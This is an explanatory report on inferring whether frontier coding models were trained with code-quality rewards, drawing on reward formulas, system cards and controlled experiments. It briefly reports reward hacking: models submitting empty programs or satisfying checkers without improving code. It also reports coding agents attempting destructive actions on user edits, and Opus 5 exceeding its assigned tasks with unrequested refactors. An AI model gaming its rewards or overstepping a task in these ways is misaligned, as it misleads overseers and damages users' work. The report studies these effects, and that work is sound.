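# Inferring undisclosed code-quality rewards in frontier AI models

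## What code-quality rewards are and why outsiders must infer them

A code-quality reward is a training signal that scores a language model's code for readability, maintainability or style, beyond whether the code passes its tests. Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, train them heavily on programming but rarely say whether they used such a signal. Outsiders must infer this from the company's documents and the code the model produces, which is hard because several other parts of training also shape how code looks.

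### How a coding model learns

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of prose and code. Post-training is everything that follows. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) complain in *Rufus-Air* that most published accounts of post-training leave out details another team would need. They describe their own recipe, built at Amazon on an openly released base model, much more fully than usual.

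The recipe begins with fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate about nine million examples. Programming made up about 35% of the text at this stage. Other models wrote many of the examples, so the model can pick up their style habits before any reward is applied. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

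Chang and colleagues ran seven reinforcement-learning stages in sequence, two of them on code. In the first code stage, the model wrote 64 attempts at each contest-style problem, and a script ran each attempt against up to 50 tests. The reward was 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise. In the second, the model worked as an agent, issuing shell commands to carry out terminal tasks or repair a repository, and again earned 1 only if all the tests passed at the end. Neither reward included a term for readability. The final stage used a reward model, which is trained to score outputs, to make responses concise, helpful and harmless. Such a general scorer could also change the style of code, even if no one intended to reward style.

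Unit tests, which run a piece of code on chosen inputs and check the results, are the usual reward because they take little compute and give the same result every time. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) calls them a standard post-training recipe. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers and advises developers to base rewards on execution wherever code can run, and to keep preference judgements for secondary goals. Tests are also harder to game than a judge's opinion. A model being optimised for a reward tends to find outputs that score well without being good, which is known as reward hacking. Chang and colleagues put their most gameable reward last to shorten the model's exposure to it. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) concludes that post-training has "largely avoided"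 improving code on anything other than correctness. That conclusion rests on published work, and a frontier developer's private recipe may differ.

### What a test reward leaves out

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, takes its definition of quality from the international standard ISO/IEC 25010. Under this definition, readability and maintainability cover naming, structure, complexity, idiomatic style, documentation and code smells (patterns an automatic checker flags as making code harder to maintain). Speed and security are separate characteristics, and a reward for either is not a code-quality reward as defined above.

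Take a function that computes a delivery charge. Here is one version:

```python
def shipping_fee(w, m, e):
    if m:
        if w > 20:
            return 15 if e else 10
        return 5 if e else 0
    if w > 20:
        return 20 if e else 15
    return 10 if e else 5
```

And here is another:

```python
def shipping_fee(weight_kg, is_member, is_express):
    # Members skip the base fee; both surcharges apply to everyone.
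    fee = 0 if is_member else 5
    if weight_kg > 20:
        fee += 10
    if is_express:
        fee += 5
    return fee
```

Both versions return the same fee for every combination of weight, membership and delivery speed, so they pass the same tests and earn the same reward. A programmer raising the express surcharge will change one number in the commented version, but in the other will have to work out what `e` stands for and then change four.

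| Measure | Uncommented version | Commented version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 8 | 8 |
| Comment density (share of all lines) | 0% | 12.5% |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 8 | 4 |
| Cognitive complexity | 12 | 3 |

Comment density is the number of comment lines divided by either total lines or source lines (SLOC, which exclude comments and blanks). One comment in eight lines gives 12.5% by total lines, but 14.3% by the seven source lines. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through the code, which for a single function equals the number of decision points plus one. The uncommented version has three `if` statements and four conditional expressions, so it scores 8; the commented one has three decisions in all, so it scores 4. Cognitive complexity, a score from the makers of the SonarQube checker, adds more for a decision the deeper it sits inside other decisions, which is why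 the nested version scores so badly. Studies also commonly use the Maintainability Index, which combines size, complexity and counts of operators and operands into one number, with higher meant to be better, and the number of checker findings per thousand lines of code (kLOC).

All of these are proxies. Adding the useless comment `# compute the fee` to the uncommented version raises its comment density to 11% without explaining what `e` means. Kadam cites a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions in which complexity scores carried little information once the researchers controlled for size. The two versions in the example above are the same length but differ greatly in complexity, which makes them a clearer case than most real code.

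### Adding quality to the reward

A developer who wants the commented version can add a second term:

R = R_tests + w × R_quality

R_tests is the score from the tests, R_quality scores the code's readability, maintainability or style, and the weight w sets how much quality counts relative to the tests. With w = 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary test reward. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of it, α × quality + (1 − α) × tests. Dividing by 1 − α gives the formula above with w = α/(1 − α), so an α of 0.2 corresponds to a w of 0.25. The test term is necessary because when Yao and colleagues rewarded quality alone in early trials, the model learned to submit empty programs or only comments, in which a checker finds nothing wrong.

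Real designs can be more complex than a sum. Masud and colleagues describe one that counts the preference score only if the code passes its tests, so a high preference score can't make up for failing them. R_quality can come from four sources.

Human preference comparisons, in which people see two pieces of code and choose the better one, are the most direct signal. But training generates too many programs for people to judge them as it runs. *BigCodeArena* (2025) collected about 4,700 human votes on code, while a single round of the contest-problem stage in *Rufus-Air* generated 8,192 programs. In practice, developers use the votes to train a faster scorer.

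The reward for code quality often comes from a reward model, which is trained on pairs of code samples to score the preferred one above the rejected one. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) presents this as the way to reward readability, clarity and idiomatic style, which tests miss. Paul and colleagues trained such models on more than 350,000 pairs, many of them mined from changes that GitHub projects had accepted, with readability and maintainability as one of five criteria. They built their own partly because the more than 50 existing models they tried were poor at judging anything but correctness. A reward model also learns whatever else its raters liked. Kadam points to work on general chat models in which much of the gain in reward came from longer answers, though nobody had tested that effect on code quality.

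A rubric grader is a model that scores code against a written list of criteria. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), each criterion has an importance from 1 to 3, and the grader marks it as met or unmet. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) defines the score as the weighted fraction of criteria met. Suppose the list for the delivery function asks for descriptive names (3), each price stated once (2) and fewer than 20 lines (1). The commented version scores 6/6 and the uncommented one 1/6. With w = 0.2, their total rewards are 1.20 and 1.03, whereas the tests alone gave both 1. The weak point of this method is the grader's judgment. On one benchmark that Kadam cites, language models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python.

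A rubric can score how an agent works rather than the code it writes. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses one to reward an agent for checking its work as it goes. The rubric in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) covers how the agent diagnoses faults, verifies fixes and uses its tools. The word "rubric" in a developer's paper is therefore weak evidence of a code-quality reward.

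Static analysis, the automatic inspection of code without running it, is the source of reward that needs the fewest resources. It trains a model only on what the checker checks. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) converts the findings of Pylint, a checker for Python, into a reward between 0 and 1. Yao and colleagues used another checker, MyPy, and gave 1 to code with no findings and 0 to everything else. They had MyPy flag missing type annotations, among other things. Neither version of the delivery function has type annotations, so both would score 0 regardless of how else they differ.

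### Four claims of rising specificity

"Did they reward code quality?" runs together several questions that need different evidence. It splits into four claims:

1. Code quality affected training at all. Choosing tidy examples for fine-tuning is enough to make this true. The KwaiKAT Team, for instance, scored candidate training examples partly on whether they followed the repository's conventions and kept the change small.
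2. Code quality was an explicit reward, meaning that some R_quality entered reinforcement learning with w above zero.
3. The reward took a particular form, such as a rubric grader or a static-analysis score.
4. The reward had a particular weight.

Each claim includes the one before it, so it can't be more likely than that one. Someone who gives each of the four steps a 70% chance, assuming the previous step is true, should give the final claim, about the weight, a 24% chance.

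The weight is also hard to recover for a mathematical reason. Many developers use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of attempts at one task and scores each by its distance from the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose every attempt in a group passes the tests. Each reward is then 1 + w × q, where q is that attempt's quality score. Subtracting the average removes the 1, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the w:

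(R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R) = (q − mean of q) / (standard deviation of q)

In such groups, a weight of 0.01 pushes the model towards readable code as hard as a weight of 1, so the weight matters only where some attempts pass and others fail. If the developer drops the division, as Chang and colleagues did in a stage with a noisy judge, the weight matters in every group. An outsider who sees a strong preference for tidy code therefore cannot infer w without knowing which method the developer used and how often the model already passed its tests.

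### Why the answer matters

People can supervise AI-written code only if they can read it, and its readability depends partly on what the model was rewarded for in training. Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, held workshops with software practitioners, who prioritized maintainability and readability. The practitioners warned that generated code may accelerate technical debt, the future work created by hasty coding. A reward based only on tests does not discourage code that creates this work. Robeyns (2025) set out to address this problem in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*. Kadam cites a benchmark in which AI agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python repositories.

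However, a code-quality reward does not guarantee good code. Kadam also found that optimising a single automatic quality score encourages gaming, including fixes that satisfy the checker but not the human reviewer. If a model has learned to make its code look clean, reviewers may check it too lightly. Someone deciding how closely to check a model's work therefore has reason to care what form the reward takes, as well as whether one exists.

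Outsiders have four kinds of evidence. Developers sometimes name quality as a goal or a reward in launch posts, interviews and system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing and, briefly, its training. Measurements of style across successive releases show whether comment density, complexity or the rate of checker findings changed. Tests on held-out repositories, which a model is unlikely to have seen in training, show whether its habits carry over to unfamiliar code that has its own conventions. Controlled experiments, in which researchers train models with known rewards or vary one possible cause at a time, help separate the effects of a reward from those of training examples, instructions and other influences.

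## Reading system cards, launch posts and interviews

The easiest evidence to gather is what developers have written and said about their own training. Most of it is a few sentences scattered across safety documents, launch pages and podcasts, and small differences in wording affect how strong the evidence is. Readers can find support for an opinion they already hold in almost any of these statements, so it helps to set rules for interpreting them before collecting them.

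### How to code a statement

Researchers who analyse documents "code" them, which means recording every statement in the same way so that they can compare them. For each sentence that might bear on code quality, an outsider should write down:

1. The exact words, with the document and the date of its version.
2. Who is speaking, and whether that person could know. A researcher who trained the model is a better witness than a product manager, and either is better than an interviewer's summary.
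3. Which model the sentence covers. A statement about one model does not automatically hold for its successor or for a smaller version.
4. The verb. "Trained to", "trained on", "evaluated on" and "better at" support very different conclusions.
5. The property. Fewer bugs, obedience to instructions and a well-written summary of a change are all close to code quality, but none of them is the same thing.
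6. The strongest of the four claims that the statement supports: some effect on training (claim 1), an explicit reward (claim 2), its form (claim 3) or its weight (claim 4).

The developer's wording usually determines which claim, if any, a statement supports. A statement that a model was "trained to" write code with a certain property, using reinforcement learning, can support claim 2. A statement that it was "trained on" certain tasks or data supports claim 1 only if the developer says it chose them for their quality.

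"Evaluated on" describes what the developer measured after training, so a reader can't tell from the phrase alone how closely the test relates to the training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that many of the company's alignment tests cover behaviour it does not directly target in training. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), two tests of resistance to malicious instructions come from the same data that OpenAI used for training.

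The phrase "better at" is the weakest evidence of a specific reward, because a model can improve at something nobody trained it for. For example, Anthropic says it did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and attributes the model's hacking skills to general gains in capability.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), by comparison, does describe a reward. It reports that OpenAI's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during a task. OpenAI therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during reinforcement learning, and gave the model positive reinforcement for leaving those edits alone. The passage identifies the behaviour, the stage of training and the event that earned the reward. A similar passage about writing readable code would support claim 3 and lack only the weight of the reward.

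### The codex-1 statement

OpenAI launched its coding agent Codex in May 2025. A user gives Codex a programming task, and it returns a pull request (PR), a proposed change that a project's maintainers can review and merge. It ran on codex-1, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In the system card, OpenAI (2025) said it had trained codex-1 with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to write code that "closely mirrors human style and PR preferences", to follow instructions precisely, and to run tests repeatedly until they pass.

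This is the strongest statement about code quality from either OpenAI or Anthropic in the documents discussed here. OpenAI itself says that it used reinforcement learning to train a model on style, which falls within the definition of a code-quality reward. Reinforcement learning changes a model only through the scores that its attempts receive, so if OpenAI used it to teach style, something in the scoring must have favoured style, as claim 2 states.

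The inference could still be wrong. A single sentence in a system card may loosely summarize all of post-training, and codex-1 could have learned its style by imitating well-written examples before reinforcement learning began. In that case, only claim 1 would be true. A podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, makes this less likely. In it, Hanson Wang, a researcher who helped train codex-1, described it as the same model as o3 with additional reinforcement fine-tuning, and he mentioned no separate imitation stage.

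Style could also have affected the score indirectly. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing Codex* (2025), includes the instructions that codex-1 receives with every task. Under these instructions, only committed code counts, and the model must fix any problems if "pre-commit" fails. Pre-commit checks run before the version-control system accepts a change, and many projects use them to enforce formatting. Wang said that Codex trained in the same environments that users get. If the instructions were the same too, an attempt with sloppy formatting could have received no reward even though the scorer checked only test results.

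The instructions also require the model to obey any file called AGENTS.md, where a project's owners can set rules for naming, structure and style. A reward for following instructions would then reward style wherever the owners had written such rules. Both of these routes are guesses about OpenAI's set-up. Unlike a general reward for readable code, they would have taught the model to follow a project's stated rules, with much less effect on its habits in a project that has none.

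The wording also limits what can be inferred about code quality. Human style can be bad, and a model that mirrors it will use one-letter names in a repository full of functions like `shipping_fee(w, m, e)`. "PR preferences" might refer partly to the text around the code. When Alexander Embiricos, the product lead for Codex, told Sequoia Capital what the model had to learn after o3, he listed PR descriptions and titles first, then matching the style of the codebase and testing well.

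In the launch post, OpenAI adds that aligning codex-1 with human coding preferences and standards was "a primary goal" of its training. This doesn't reveal the weight, because a goal can matter a great deal to a team and still have a small *w* in the reward formula. Since the sentence names no method, it supports only claim 1. OpenAI then says that codex-1 produces "cleaner patches" than o3, a "better at" statement that the post illustrates with a single bug fix in the astronomy library Astropy.

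In the same post, OpenAI introduces a smaller model, a version of o4-mini, and says it keeps codex-1's strengths in style. OpenAI does not explain how the smaller model acquired them. It could have been trained with the same reward or distilled from codex-1's outputs, so the statement about codex-1 may not apply to it.

Wang's account in the interview is the most detailed. He said that o3's code often fell short of a professional engineer's taste, and that much of the effort on codex-1 went into aligning it with professionals' preferences, which took a lot of specialised training. When the hosts asked how codex-1 differed from o3, he mentioned the reinforcement fine-tuning, then said "part of it" was qualitative, including style and even how the model writes comments. "Part of it" could mean part of that fine-tuning or part of the difference between the two models. The first reading supports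 claim 2, but the second supports only claim 1. Sequoia Capital was more definite than Wang in its written summary, stating that the change required extensive reinforcement learning to align the model with professional practice. This is the publisher's paraphrase, so it should not count as a separate statement.

The system card, the launch post and the interview all come from one company and concern one training run, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. An outsider should treat them as a single piece of evidence, though one that is better documented than most.

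### What OpenAI kept and dropped

In September 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025) introduced GPT-5-Codex with almost the same sentence about human style and PR preferences, adding that this was "like its predecessor, codex-1". The statement extends claim 2 to a second model. It is slightly weaker evidence than the original, because OpenAI may not have rechecked a sentence it copied from the earlier card.

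Two months later, OpenAI left the phrase out of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card. It wrote that the model, like its predecessors, had trained on real software engineering tasks such as creating PRs, reviewing code, building frontends and answering questions. This "trained on" statement includes no objective. A model can learn to create PRs when it is rewarded only for passing tests, so the sentence supports none of the four claims.

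OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (December 2025) opens by listing what GPT-5.2-Codex does better, including large refactors and migrations. Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does. Existing tests can check whether a refactor has broken anything, so a test reward can teach a model to refactor safely without any judgment on whether the new structure is easier to read. Better refactoring therefore need not mean that the model was rewarded for maintainability.

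In the data and training section of the March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI lists broad sources of data and explains that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. It doesn't mention code style there. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI does describe one specific coding habit, reporting that it trained its agents to undo their own changes after long tasks while protecting the user's work.

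The longest account of the training material for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a form that European law requires. In this form, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports using source code, interactions from products including Codex (subject to users' privacy settings), material that experienced professionals created for the company, and synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It also reports that specialised models generated examples for coding and other subjects. The form covers where data came from and has no field for rewards, so the absence of a code-quality reward from it is not evidence about whether OpenAI used one.

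OpenAI does state on the form that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, so Astra could not have inherited codex-1's habits by starting from codex-1's weights. The form also says that Astra was trained on synthetic data from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6. If those models wrote tidy code, Astra could have learned to do the same from their examples without being rewarded for it.

It is unclear why the style phrase disappeared after September 2025. OpenAI may have dropped the reward, kept it but stopped mentioning it, or simply shortened the introduction. System cards are mainly safety reports, so the training details they include tend to concern safety. For example, OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra credits new safety-training techniques with making the model harder to manipulate. The reward for leaving a user's edits alone is also related to safety because it prevents data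 loss. A reward for descriptive variable names would have no obvious place in a system card.

OpenAI has also trained for style without telling users at the time how far the effects reached. Daniel Vaughan's *The Goblin Incident* (2026) describes how a reward tied to a playful "Nerdy" personality spread unwanted writing habits through every model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 before the company published an explanation. That case concerned prose, but it is a good reason not to treat a company's silence about a reward at launch as a denial that it used one.

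### OpenAI's post on verifying code

The most informative later document is a research post from December 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, in which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues describe a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The reviewer reads a proposed change, explores the repository, runs code and comments on problems. In one section, Trębacz and colleagues contrast this product with the checks OpenAI uses while training models to write code.

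They write that OpenAI relies on automated checks during training to reduce errors at scale. It would rather catch as many potential mistakes as possible than avoid false alarms, so it is acceptable for "these reward models to be over-sensitive". The checks can also use extra information about a task, which lets them enforce precise instruction-following without guessing what the user wanted.

The passage shows that OpenAI used learned scorers as well as unit tests to train its coding models. This makes a code-quality reward more plausible, since OpenAI evidently had the means to apply one. But the passage mentions scoring only for errors and instruction-following, not for readability, maintainability or style, and it doesn't name a particular model. Under the coding rules, it supports none of the four claims.

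Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model which over-optimises for its training reward may learn behaviours such as "overly cautious or stylised outputs that frustrate users". In context, this describes a possible side effect of rewarding something else, not an admission that OpenAI rewards style. For example, a model trained against an over-sensitive error checker might wrap every operation in error handling, or add comments explaining why a suspicious line is safe. An outsider who measured the result would see more comments and longer functions, and could easily mistake them for the effects of a reward for documentation.

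The post also explains when a comment from the reviewer is worth making. The reviewer should favour comments that maximise:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Trębacz and colleagues use the example of a spelling mistake in a code comment in a private research notebook to explain why a reviewer's remarks on style can do more harm than good. The reviewer is certainly right about the mistake, so P(correct) is 1 and the false-alarm term is zero. But fixing it saves almost nothing, and reading the remark still takes the user time, so the total is negative.

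This doesn't show that OpenAI ignores style in training, because OpenAI says the reviewer and the training reward need different designs. But it also says it monitors how well the reviewer grades Codex's own code. If OpenAI ever used this reviewer as a reward, it would probably encourage tidy code only weakly.

### Anthropic's cards

Anthropic includes a standard paragraph on training in the system cards for its Claude models. In the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, published that November, the paragraph lists data sources including the public web, paid contractors, users who had opted in, and material generated inside the company. Anthropic then states that post-training aimed to make the model "helpful, honest, and harmless", using techniques that included reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback. A separate paragraph mentions workers who help improve the models through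 tasks such as choosing between responses.

Some of those choices may have concerned code, which could have introduced a preference for readable code into training, but the card doesn't state this. The phrase "trained to be helpful" doesn't specify any property of code, and it would be equally true of a model whose coding reward depended only on passing tests.

Anthropic's later descriptions are even less detailed. On its Transparency Hub, the company says it post-trained Claude Opus 4.7 to be an effective assistant whose behaviour fits Claude's constitution, its published statement of the model's values. Anthropic uses nearly the same wording in the Opus 5 card of July 2026 and no longer names any technique in the training paragraph. It doesn't mention code quality in either passage, but says in both that the training data included synthetic data from other models, so style could have passed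 from one model to another, as it could have at OpenAI.

The Opus 5 card also shows that a missing phrase is weak evidence of a change in training. Anthropic no longer names reinforcement learning in the standard training paragraph, but a later section of the card describes a review of about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of reinforcement learning, across thousands of training environments. OpenAI could likewise still be training for human style, even though it dropped its phrase about it.

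That review gives a rare view of a frontier model during training. Anthropic used another Claude model to summarise the episodes, and various Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full. One published excerpt shows Opus 5 estimating how likely some Swift code was to compile, which concerns whether the code works rather than whether it is readable. The review also found that the model frequently went beyond its assigned task, especially when coding.

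This could mean that code quality wasn't rewarded, since reviewers generally prefer small, focused changes, and a strong reward for them should have made larger ones rare by the final phase. It could also come from a reward for clean code, if the model learned that tidying nearby functions raised its score. Anthropic reports elsewhere in the card that at high effort settings Opus 5 tends to refactor code and make other improvements nobody asked for. The observation is therefore mostly evidence against a strong penalty for oversized changes, and only weak evidence about whether readability was rewarded.

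Anthropic's more recent coding tests do cover quality. Its main coding results for Opus 4.5 came from SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, which check whether the model completes software and command-line tasks. The Opus 5 card adds FrontierCode, a Cognition benchmark that combines hidden tests with a weighted rubric for code quality. Digital Applied (2026) reports that FrontierCode was already in the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5. So by mid-2026, Anthropic was measuring and publishing a score that depended partly on quality. This gave it a reason to improve quality, but a company can report a benchmark without training for it. Anthropic's general claim that Claude Sonnet 5 is better at coding than Sonnet 4.6 is even weaker evidence that it rewarded quality in training.

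### When a disclosure is wrong

All this coding assumes that developers describe their training correctly, and sometimes they don't. The Opus 4.5 card reports results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a model infers a rule from a few coloured grids. In the first version of the card, Anthropic wrongly stated that it had trained only on the puzzles that the benchmark's makers publish for training. In a correction dated 24 November 2025, it stated that it had trained on a reshuffled mixture of the public training and public test puzzles. The reported scores came from a separate, semi-private set on which it had not trained, so they did not depend directly on memorised answers.

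The same list of changes shows that on 5 December Anthropic added a paragraph to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering. The first version lacked this paragraph even though the practice was already in place, so anyone who took its absence as evidence that the practice had stopped would have been misled. The coding procedure therefore records the version as well as the document, and an outsider should return to a card some weeks after release.

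Developers can also be unsure of what they trained on. Anthropic describes using several filters to remove test questions from the training data, but it later found that rephrased questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, remained there with their answers. One clue was a response in which the model gave the correct answer after its working had led to a different number.

The correction suggests that errors in specific claims are more likely to come to light than errors in vague ones, though a single correction doesn't show how often system cards are wrong. Anthropic's original sentence about ARC-AGI was specific enough to be recognized as false. OpenAI's phrase about human style is so broad that almost any training recipe with some attention to style would satisfy it, so an error would be hard to detect and unlikely to be corrected.

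The table applies the coding rules to the main statements. "None" means the statement could be true even if code quality had played no part in training.

| Statement | Model | Kind of statement | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, system card: reinforcement learning to mirror human style and PR preferences | codex-1 | Trained to | 2: explicit reward |
| OpenAI, launch post: human coding preferences were a primary training goal | codex-1 | Trained to, no method given | 1: quality affected training |
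| OpenAI, launch post: cleaner patches than o3 | codex-1 | Better at | None |
| Wang, in Sequoia Capital's interview: fine-tuning, style and comments | codex-1 | Trained to, wording ambiguous | 2 on one reading, otherwise 1 |
| OpenAI, system card: codex-1 sentence repeated | GPT-5-Codex | Trained to | 2: explicit reward |
| OpenAI, system card: PR creation, code review and other tasks | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Trained on | None |
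| Trębacz and colleagues: over-sensitive reward models for errors and instruction-following | Not specified | Trained to, but a different property | None |
| OpenAI, system card: stronger on refactors and migrations | GPT-5.2-Codex | Better at | None |
| OpenAI, system card: reinforcement learning for reasoning | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Trained to, but a different property | None |
| OpenAI, training summary: synthetic data, including coding examples | GPT-6 Astra | Trained on | None |
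| Anthropic, system card: human and AI feedback for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | Claude Opus 4.5 | Trained to, but a different property | None |
| Anthropic, system card: post-training towards the values in the constitution | Claude Opus 5 | Trained to, but a different property | None |
| Anthropic, system card: FrontierCode, with a code-quality rubric | Claude Opus 5 | Evaluated on | None |

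## What known code-quality rewards do to a model's code

When a developer's documents don't make clear whether it used a code-quality reward, an outsider can look for signs of one in the code the model writes. That requires knowing how such rewards affect the code of models known to have been trained with them. A few researchers and smaller companies have publicly described using these rewards. The researchers ran properly controlled experiments, but on fairly small models. The companies train much larger models but publish little about what the quality reward itself changed.

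### A reward built from static analysis

Robeyns and Laurence Aitchison, at the University of Bristol, trained models with and without a quality reward and compared the models' code. The reward came from codequal_analyzer, a Python library they built from Pylint, MyPy, several other checkers and some checks of their own. It detects weaknesses listed by an industry consortium, such as unused variables, missing documentation and excessive complexity. It also covers security, speed and reliability, so only part of the score measures code quality in the strict sense.

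Each finding has a weight that depends on its severity, from 0.5 for a piece of information to 10 for a critical fault. The library adds the weights to get a total, W, and then calculates:

quality = 1 / (1 + W)

Code with no findings scores 1. One low-severity finding, with a weight of 1, halves the score to 0.5, but a tenth such finding only lowers it from 0.10 to 0.09. A model therefore gains much more by removing the last few findings than by improving very messy code. W also isn't divided by length, so a longer program has more chances to lose points.

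The full reward was:

R = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × tests + 0.5 × quality

The format score checks that the answer is a single, properly marked block of code, and the test score is the share of unit tests passed. Quality counts for more than correctness here, which has odd consequences under GRPO, the method that compares a group of attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model makes three attempts, all correctly formatted:

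| Attempt | Tests passed | W | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clean | All | 0 | 1.00 | +1.41 |
| Correct, two minor findings | All | 2 | 0.67 | −0.82 |
| Clean but wrong | None | 0 | 0.70 | −0.59 |

The advantage is how far an attempt's reward is above or below the group's average (0.79), measured in standard deviations (0.15). GRPO makes each word or symbol in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It also limits the size of each update and adds a small penalty for drifting far from the reference model, the checkpoint where reinforcement learning began. In this example, training pushes the model away from the correct program with two minor findings more strongly than from the program that fails every test.

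Robeyns and Aitchison used 200 Python problems, which they generated with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro because standard benchmark problems were too simple to reveal differences in quality. Each problem included flawed code for the model to improve. In one case, that code kept an unnecessary log file and scrambled category names with a hash function for no reason. They trained three small open models with the full reward, and trained control versions without the quality term. On problems held back from training, the results were:

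| Model | Quality score, control → rewarded | Test score, control → rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

The quality score rose for all three models, and the rewarded code was shorter on average, as the formula implies. OLMo's test score fell by almost nine points, although Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that correctness did not suffer. OLMo was the weakest of the three models, and a model that rarely passes the tests may earn reward more easily by tidying its code than by fixing it.

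Annotators compared 159 pairs of answers from the rewarded and control versions of Qwen to check whether the model had only learned to satisfy the checkers. The answers were in random order, and the annotators did not know which version had written each one. They chose the rewarded version's code as higher quality 78.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%). This is good evidence that people could see the improvement, but nobody tested whether the code was easier to change later.

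The published examples show what the annotators may have been responding to. In one, the control code imports a mathematics library it never uses, while the rewarded code drops the import, adds type annotations and handles empty input at the start. Other rewarded answers still have faults. One computes a hash it never uses, and another declares that its function returns an integer but sometimes returns the word "Overflow". These faults appeared even though the code-quality library includes checks for both kinds, so a few bad samples can't show that a model had no quality reward.

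### What happened under controlled conditions

A reward based on a checker should improve the properties the checker scores more than those it doesn't score. Most published studies can't be used to test this, because they measure only the quality dimensions they targeted. Of the 124 training studies in Kadam's review, only 15 measured any others. Kadam therefore ran new experiments that scored every output in several ways.

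The training experiments used two versions of Google's open model Gemma 4, with 31 billion and 26 billion parameters. Kadam trained each in three ways:

- **Imitation:** the model learned from solutions that passed the tests and had no checker findings.
- **Preference training:** the model saw pairs of passing solutions and learned to favour the one with fewer findings.
- **Reinforcement learning:** GRPO rewarded solutions for passing the tests with no findings.

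The findings came from Pylint and two security checkers. Kadam compared the trained models with best-of-four, in which the original model writes four solutions and a program filters them with the example tests, then selects the one with the lowest weighted count of findings. The trained models also had four attempts and the same selection, so their advantage over best-of-four comes from training. Each cell in the table below gives the result for the 31-billion-parameter model, then the 26-billion-parameter one.

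| Method | Maintainability issues per kLOC | Cognitive complexity | AI judge's rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt | 26.5 / 28.9 | 9.8 / 9.7 | 3.7 / 4.0 |
| Original model, best-of-four | 19.2 / 20.7 | 8.9 / 9.9 | 4.5 / 4.3 |
| Imitation | 16.7 / 18.1 | 8.5 / 9.6 | 4.5 / 4.4 |
| Preference training | 15.1 / 16.7 | 8.7 / 9.7 | 4.5 / 4.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 12.9 / 14.0 | 8.4 / 9.4 | 4.5 / 4.4 |

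Reinforcement learning removed about a third of the issues that remained under best-of-four. Any change in cognitive complexity was within the margin of error on both models. The judge's rating rose by 0.17 on the smaller model and by a negligible 0.03 on the larger one. Human raters scored the reinforcement-learning outputs 0.07 points higher than those from best-of-four on a five-point scale, within the margin of error of 0.26.

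Security followed the same pattern. Compared with best-of-four, reinforcement learning lowered the share of programs with a flagged security issue by 8 to 9 points, but it made no clear difference on CWEval, a benchmark that tests whether code is both working and secure. This contrast between scored and unscored properties is the most useful trace in the review. Its size is partly due to the method, because SonarQube, which counted the issues, also included reports from the checkers used in training.

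Differences in baseline and model size may explain why the human ratings differ from the strong preference that Robeyns and Aitchison found. Their control model had no quality signal, whereas Kadam's best-of-four baseline already selected clean code. On the larger Gemma model, selection alone raised the judge's rating by 0.74 over a single attempt, and adding reinforcement learning brought the gain to 0.77. Kadam's models were also roughly ten times the size of Qwen and may have made fewer mistakes that a rater would notice.

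Imitation reduced issues by about 40% as much as reinforcement learning did, measured against best-of-four. The claim that quality affected training at all (claim 1) and the claim that it was an explicit reward (claim 2) can therefore predict the same kind of change in code, differing only in size. An outsider rarely knows how large the change should be.

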